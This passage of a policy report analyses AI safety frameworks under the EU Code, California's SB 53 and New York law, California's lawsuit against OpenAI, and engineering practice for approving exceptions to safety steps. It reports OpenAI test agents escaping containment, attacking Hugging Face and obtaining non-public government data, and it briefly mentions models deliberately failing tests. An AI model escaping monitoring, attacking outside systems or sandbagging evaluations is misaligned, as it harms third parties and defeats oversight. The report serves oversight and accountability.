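Signatories to the safety chapter promise to write a framework, carry it out and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for that judgement themselves, but the Code requires them to cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. At least once a year, they must assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any failures to follow it, with reasons. When they revise it, they must record what changed and why. The EU's AI Office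 receives the full text, so it can also compare the developer's conduct with the framework.

The Code also lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer decides this separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

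The new model must then meet three conditions. It must not introduce a materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. And the developer must know of no other difference, for example in the tools the model can use, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

If the model qualifies for a particular risk, the developer does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its model report. The developer still has to do its own assessment of the model and report to the AI Office.

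Requiring the developer to gather evidence about the new model before relying on the old one is a sensible way to handle the claim that a step does not apply. Ariane 5's engineers would have failed a similar test, since they knew the new rocket would follow a different path from Ariane 4. A coding model that scored no higher than its predecessor on cyberattack benchmarks might still fail if it could now work unsupervised for days.

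The main weakness is that small differences can accumulate. If ten successive models each score one point higher than the last, and the developer treats one point as negligible, the tenth will be ten points above the original. Comparing every model with the same reference would prevent this. Benchmarks can also miss a new ability. In addition, the developer makes the first judgement about whether a model qualifies, and it saves time and money if the model does.

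| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Can the developer revise its framework? | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days of a material change | Yes, under similar rules | Yes, but signatories must give the AI Office the new text and reasons |
| Approved route to a reduced assessment | None | None | Yes, under the Code |
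| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but breaking a promise in the Code is not automatically a breach. The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which might cost it more than the fine.

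### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, and it made a simpler accusation in September 2026. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework that May to satisfy the law. It committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. The four categories match the risks in the EU's Code, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with both laws in mind.

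According to Forlini, OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards had a section for any of the four categories. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. If a court agreed and imposed the maximum penalty for each of the three, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

OpenAI says that it complied and that the newer document explains how the practices in its Preparedness Framework fit legal requirements. This reply is stronger for cyber risk than for loss of control. Readers can learn a good deal about Astra's cyber risk from its Critical rating, even without a tier number. But the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated by attacking Hugging Face.

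Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what it did privately. If it never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, it may have followed the framework but still breached the separate duty to summarise its risk assessments when releasing a model. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the tiers and the dates it assigned them. The Midas Project's analysis is a private group's accusation, and no court has ruled on it.

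### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. His office had opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September, it demanded information from OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The case concerns safeguards missing during tests, but its main claims don't rest on SB 53. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" can include breaches of other laws, a breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim.

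The older laws give the state some advantages. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can order a company to change its conduct. The state can also rely on any misleading statement to the public, including one that is not in OpenAI's framework.

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments with constant oversight, but actually "deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting with and training its models". According to the complaint, OpenAI also used a flawed testing environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. The state calls the attack foreseeable and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

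OpenAI has accepted some of the underlying facts but disputes much of what California makes of them:

| California's allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | California says the figure came from OpenAI, which says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs | In its own report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner |
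| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI denies this and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI has not accepted this and describes its work since the attack as "extensive and transparent" |

Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI denies having obstructed the state. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the figure of 80 refers to losses of control that the company itself reported, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. In one of the more serious cases in the complaint, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

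To win its deception claim, California will have to show that OpenAI made particular statements that were likely to mislead people, and that its practice differed from them. Showing that a test environment failed would not be enough. A developer that had openly described which protections it removed during tests would be harder to sue on this ground, even if its containment failed.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state also argues that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI could answer that the known attacks affected a limited number of organisations and that developers need to test a model's hacking ability before releasing it. That need justifies switching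 off classifiers but not testing without monitoring.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other developers have disclosed similar escapes, which may show that the problem is hard to prevent, but that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

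California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's parent foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of them, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading communication to a customer as a violation, as California courts have done in some other cases.

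A court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge might require better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would add to what is known, because METR's investigators couldn't examine OpenAI's earlier decisions. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the parties settle.

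IBTimes UK reported after the filing that no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Whether these laws reward vague promises

Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every model for four weeks, while another's promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both then give a model the same three weeks of outside testing, the first developer has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't. This gives developers a reason to write vaguer promises.

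Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, similarly told Fortune that under the law it is "totally up to them [developers] to choose what the rules are". This slightly overstates developers' freedom, because SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover. But a developer can address each subject with a weak commitment.

Developers can also keep their firmest promises out of the document that the law enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that could go further than the law. That policy contained the promise to pause that Anthropic removed in February 2026 and the deadline that critics say the company missed for Claude Mythos Preview. Breaking these promises would not by itself have breached SB 53's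 duty to follow a published framework, unless the compliance framework also contained them.

Keeping two documents has an innocent explanation. A legal framework has to cover particular subjects in language a court can apply, while a voluntary policy can include ambitious goals that the company might miss. If every goal became enforceable, Anthropic might stop publishing the difficult ones. But a reader who sees a promise in the voluntary policy may assume the state can enforce it.

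The separation also doesn't remove all legal risk. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it, and the Unfair Competition Law is broader still. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company knew it wasn't using, the policy's voluntary status would be a poor defence. It would be different if Anthropic made a promise sincerely and later changed its mind.

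OpenAI's risk tiers are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework after SB 53 took effect, knowing that California could enforce it, and still included a specific promise about loss of control that its older framework lacked. The EU's requirements may explain this, since signatories to the Code have to cover that risk. If so, the EU's detailed legal requirements made a self-written framework more specific, and California's law made it enforceable.

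SB 53's fines are low, which also limits how much a developer gains by keeping its promises vague. A precise promise with a 10% chance of leading to a $1 million fine would cost the developer $100,000 on average, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more. But fines this small also give a developer little reason to keep a promise that would delay a profitable release.

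The best argument for flexible rules is that legislators don't know which tests will work on future models. A law that fixed a list of tests in 2025 might have required developers to keep running tests that newer models recognise and deliberately fail. Developers can replace a poor test much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and they know their models better than regulators do.

This is a strong argument for letting developers choose their methods, but it doesn't justify vagueness about what they did. A developer could leave the choice of tests open in its framework but commit to publishing, with each release, which tests it ran, how long they took and who carried them out. It could then drop an outdated test without breaking its commitment, and outsiders could see that it had done so.

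## How to decide on an exception and record it

Engineers who build spacecraft, weapons and aircraft also find that some required steps don't suit a particular project. Their rules let a team ask for an exception, but the team has to explain it in writing and get it accepted by someone with the right authority before the project goes ahead. AI developers can copy most of this process.

### How engineers grant exceptions

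NASA's *Software Engineering Requirements* (2022) sorts software into six classes, from programs that astronauts' lives depend on to office tools, and marks which requirements apply to each class. "Shall" always means a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "will" only an expected outcome, so NASA's projects avoid much of the confusion over verbs in AI frameworks. A project that wants relief from a requirement submits its reasons, a risk evaluation and supporting material. NASA calls all such relief "tailoring", including waivers.

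A NASA project can't grant itself an exception to a requirement. Each requirement has a designated authority, such as an engineering or safety official, who approves or refuses the request and signs a table showing how the project will meet each requirement. The authority must also confirm any claim that a requirement doesn't apply, so a team can't skip a step just by calling it irrelevant. Other organisations that the exception could affect must agree to it. Only NASA's chief of safety can make the final decision on an exception to the requirement for independent verification, in which a separate organisation checks the software. The project's manager must formally accept the risk, and if people could be hurt, they or their spokesperson must agree to take it.

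Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, a manufacturer can omit or change a safety activity if it records the change in its safety plan and can explain why the result is still adequate.

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sets rules for who may accept a remaining danger. Staff rate each danger by how severe and how likely the harm is. Under a 2013 version of the department's acquisition policy, a programme manager could accept low and medium risks, but only more senior officials could accept serious and high ones. Whoever accepted a risk had to do so before anyone was exposed to the danger. AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces a passage of the standard that also requires a representative of the system's users to agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. If accident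 reports or users' experience later change the estimate, the revised risk also needs an official's acceptance.

In US aviation, a manufacturer can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find that a design has an "equivalent level of safety" when the design can't comply with a rule as written. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) describes the process. The manufacturer supplies the data. The local FAA office working on the project then writes a memorandum that names the rule, describes the design, lists the features that compensate for not meeting the rule, and explains why they make the design as safe as the rule intended. The office recommends approval, but the FAA directorate responsible for that area decides, and must do so before the FAA approves the design. The FAA publishes the memorandum.

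The FAA introduced formal papers for such issues because staff used to handle them in conversations and letters, and many problems stayed unresolved until late in a project. The FAA also treats a paper that keeps recurring on different projects as a sign that it should write general guidance. An AI developer that grants the same exception to every model could likewise revise its protocol.

| | NASA software | US military systems | US aircraft designs |
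|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The project | The programme manager | The manufacturer |
| Who approves | The authority designated for that requirement | A more senior official for a greater risk | An FAA directorate, on a local office's recommendation |
| Evidence | Reasons, a risk evaluation and supporting material | The severity and probability of harm | Compensating features and an argument that they are as safe as the rule |
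| When to look again | The software moves into another class | New data change the risk, or the system or its use changes | The design loses a feature on which the finding depends |

The FAA's test is the strictest, because a manufacturer can't justify extra danger by showing that a rule is expensive. A manufacturer can petition for an exemption from a burdensome rule, but the exemption must provide at least equal safety and serve the public interest, according to the FAA's *Petition For Exemption Guide*. AI developers often can't apply this test, because their protocols rarely state how much safety a step is supposed to provide. A developer that can't show equal safety has to admit that it is accepting extra risk, as the military does, and say who accepted it.

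The military and NASA also ask for the agreement of users or the people taking the risk. This agreement is harder to get for AI. A test pilot can agree to fly a plane with a known fault, but patients have no chance to agree to the risk that a chatbot will help someone attack their hospital's computers. The developer therefore needs someone on staff whose job is to argue for them.

These systems mostly reopen exceptions in response to events rather than on set dates. That makes sense for an aircraft design that may stay the same for decades. But an AI model can gain new tools, new customers and a successor within months, and NASA's accumulated shuttle waivers suggest that people don't reliably notice when an old exception should end. An exception to an AI safety protocol therefore needs both an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner.

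### A procedure in seven steps

A project can combine these practices into a short procedure:

1. Check whether a law, a contract or a published framework makes the step binding. A developer that California's law covers, for example, can't drop a test its own framework requires unless the framework allows the exception.
2. Write down what the step is for and who uses its results.
3. State the reason for leaving it out, then test that reason against evidence from this project.
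4. Choose a compensating measure that could catch the same fault before it hurts anyone outside the project. A check the team was going to do anyway doesn't count.
5. Get approval from someone who doesn't own the deadline, before the departure begins.
6. Set an expiry date and the conditions for stopping early, and name the person who will stop the project.
7. Record the decision and disclose as much of it as possible.

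The legal check comes before the risk estimate because no estimate can make an illegal exception legal, and a team that starts with the estimate may waste its time. The purpose comes before the reason because a team that writes down the reason first may describe the purpose to suit that reason. Approval comes after the compensating measure because the approver has to judge what the team will actually do.

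Minor exceptions need less work. If a test will finish three days late and nobody will use the model in the meantime, a few lines and a signature should be enough. If every small change requires ten pages, people will learn to avoid the procedure.

### Choosing someone to approve it

An exception needs an approver whose pay, promotion and standing with their manager don't depend on meeting the deadline. They also need enough time and technical knowledge to disagree with the team, and the power to refuse. In a small company, the approver could be a board member or an engineer from another organisation.

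Even a good approver can be worn down or bypassed. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts a dangerous request 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A team that can ask up to five approvers until one agrees would get approval about 67% of the time. The FAA limits this problem by requiring anyone who wants to reopen a settled issue to bring new information or a new proposal. Under such a rule, Thiokol's managers would have needed new evidence to reverse their advice against launching Challenger in the cold.

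An approver can also be too strict, refusing every exception because they get blamed for accidents but never for delays. It helps to give the approver a deadline to answer and to require reasons for refusals as well as approvals. The team's manager should still accept the risk in writing, as at NASA, so that the team can't treat safety as the approver's responsibility alone.

Anthropic has rules on conflicts of interest for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have family or romantic relationships with Anthropic's staff or live with them. The policy also warns against choosing reviewers whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust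 has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

These rules apply to people who comment on Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about a model. The chief executive is responsible for both the company's safety and its deadlines. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments will usually arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. Until it does, outside review is more likely to embarrass the company over a bad decision than to prevent it.

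### Working through a case: a two-week external test

Suppose a developer has finished its internal tests of a new chatbot, and the product team wants to skip a two-week external test to release it sooner. The earlier example of three checks used estimates of a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw, a 5% chance that the internal checks share a blind spot, and a 10% chance that the external test misses a flaw. With those estimates, skipping the external test raises the chance of harm by about 0.19 percentage points.

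If the flaw would cost the company $500 million, the expected loss is about $1 million. If it would do $5 billion of damage, including outsiders' losses, the expected loss is about $10 million. As in the earlier example of a two-week test, the delay costs the company $4 million and its customers $1 million.

The team has options between running the full test and skipping it. A one-week external test would halve the cost of the delay but might miss 25% of flaws instead of 10%. Alternatively, the developer could release the chatbot to a small group of customers while the full test runs. Suppose this group accounts for 40% of the early revenue and benefits, and giving it access for two weeks carries 2% of the risk that skipping the test would add.

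| Option | Added chance of harm | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test before release | 0 | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
| One-week test | 0.00032 | $2.2 million | $4.1 million |
| Limited release during the full test | 0.00004 | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |
| No external test | 0.0019 | $1.0 million | $9.6 million |

Counting everyone's costs, the limited release costs the least and skipping the test costs the most. But the company itself would save $1.4 million by skipping the test instead of choosing the limited release, so someone responsible for the product's revenue shouldn't make the decision.

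Since the inputs are guesses, the approver should ask which of them would change the answer:

| Changed assumption | Expected loss to everyone from skipping | Cheapest option for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.6 million | Limited release |
| The internal checks share no blind spot | $5.4 million | Limited release |
| The chance of a shared blind spot is 20% | $22.3 million | Limited release |
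| The external testers have the same blind spot as the internal ones | $5.1 million | Limited release |
| The chance of a dangerous flaw is 0.5% | $2.4 million | No external test |

The most important assumption here is the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. Skipping the test is the cheapest option only if that chance is below about 0.6%. To support such a low figure from past results alone, the team would need about 500 earlier models, none with a dangerous flaw.

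The case for the limited release also depends on how much harm a small group of customers can cause or suffer. If the limited release carried more than about 11% of the added risk of skipping the test, the one-week test would be better, and above about 21% it would be better to delay the release. A limited release works well against faults that do more harm as more people use the model. It does much less against a model that might break out of the company's systems, because that could happen even with no customers.

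The team's reason for its request was that the external testers would only repeat the internal tests. The safety officer can check this by comparing the test plans. Suppose she finds that both internal teams reached the model only through the company's app, although some customers will connect their own software directly to the model. The team's reason is then false. The team can now test direct connections, but it missed this gap until someone asked. It may have missed others, so the 5% estimate for a shared blind spot should stay.

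This discovery also helps the safety officer choose compensating measures. She can restrict the limited release to the app, which the internal teams did test, until the external testers have finished. The finished record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | External testers complete a two-week test before any release |
| Request | 2 March: the product team asks to drop the test |
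| Decision | Request refused. The safety officer allows a limited release from 9 March while the full test runs. General release must wait for the results |
| Legal check | 3 March: the company's lawyer confirms that the framework lets the safety officer change the timing of this test, and that no law or contract forbids the limited release |
| Purpose of the step | To find dangerous flaws that internal testers miss |
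| Reason for the request | The team said that internal tests covered the same ground. They did not, because nobody had tested direct connections |
| Compensating measures | Only 200 vetted business customers have access, through the company's app. Direct connections and fine-tuning stay off. Staff review flagged conversations every day |
| Added risk | A 0.00004 chance of harm, or an expected loss of $0.2 million if the harm is $5 billion. The least certain inputs are the chance of a flaw and the danger from 200 customers |
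| Who bears the risk | The 200 customers, who have agreed in writing, and outsiders, who have not. The safety officer considered the outsiders' interests |
| Approval | 5 March: the safety officer, who reports to the board and whose pay does not depend on the release |
| Acceptance of risk | 5 March: the head of product |
| Disagreement | One internal tester wanted to wait for the first week of external results. Her note is attached |
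| Conditions for stopping | The external testers report a serious flaw, a customer gets around the safeguards, monitoring fails for an hour, or anyone gains direct access |
| Who stops it | The on-call security engineer, without asking the product team |
| Expiry | 23 March. If the test is unfinished, access ends until the safety officer approves a new record |
| Disclosure | The system card published on 9 March includes this record, without the tester's name. The company adds the test results by 30 March |

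The company could withhold details that would help an attacker, such as exactly what the monitoring software looks for. It should still publish the dates, so that outsiders can check that approval came before the release and that the exception ended when the company said it would.

### What AI developers already have

Anthropic's 2024 account of its shortfalls contains parts of such a record. For the tests it finished three days late, Anthropic named the requirement, gave a reason for the delay and described a remedy. It didn't say who agreed to the delay, whether they did so before the deadline, or how it concluded that the added risk was minimal. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone decided to delay the tests or the deadline simply passed.

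The same account included a different kind of shortfall. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give enough warning before models grew to six times the scale. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and Anthropic said its methods couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind anyway. It relied on rough predictions and changed the policy to acknowledge the problem. Revising the policy was better than issuing a series of waivers, because every model would have needed one. But Anthropic still needed a compensating measure to detect danger early, as the buffer was meant to do, and rough predictions are a weak one.

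Anthropic concluded from its review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. Under its later policy, when the company reports a noteworthy deviation from the safeguards in a Risk Report, it must discuss how the deviation affected overall risk. Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. It doesn't say the same about temporary changes, although the theft of a model during a temporary gap in safeguards can do lasting damage.

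Staff need a way to report departures that nobody approved. Anthropic's policy lets them choose who receives a report of suspected noncompliance, and the options include at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, correct any problem it confirms and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary that includes unsubstantiated reports, so it can see whether managers are dismissing an unusual number. In March 2026 Anthropic also published an informal process for employees to ask whether something might break the policy.

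That last addition could be especially useful for exceptions. An employee unsure whether a shortened test counts as a departure can ask without accusing anyone, and the company might learn of the problem before the release. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The channel also seems to be open to research partners and to external testers of Anthropic's models, who may be the first to notice that a company has given them too little time.

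Reports from staff depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to speak up, so outsiders have also proposed regular checks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues argue that an independent party should assess whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the developer applies it reduce the risk enough. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

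A developer can pass a compliance review by perfectly following a weak protocol, as Boeing might have before Starliner's failed flight. But compliance is easier to judge, because the reviewer can compare documents and dates without deciding how much danger is acceptable.

The exception records would be a good place for a reviewer to start. Suppose a company made 40 exceptions in a year and approved 4 of them only after the departure had begun. A reviewer who checked 10 of the 40 at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one late approval. Checking all 40 would take longer but would find all 4, if the recorded dates were genuine.

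The reviewer would still miss any step that the team skipped without recording it. To find such steps, the reviewer has to choose required steps from the protocol itself and ask for evidence that someone carried them out, such as test logs, invoices from external testers or raw results. If the evidence is missing and no exception record explains why, the company has either lost its records or departed from its protocol without approval.
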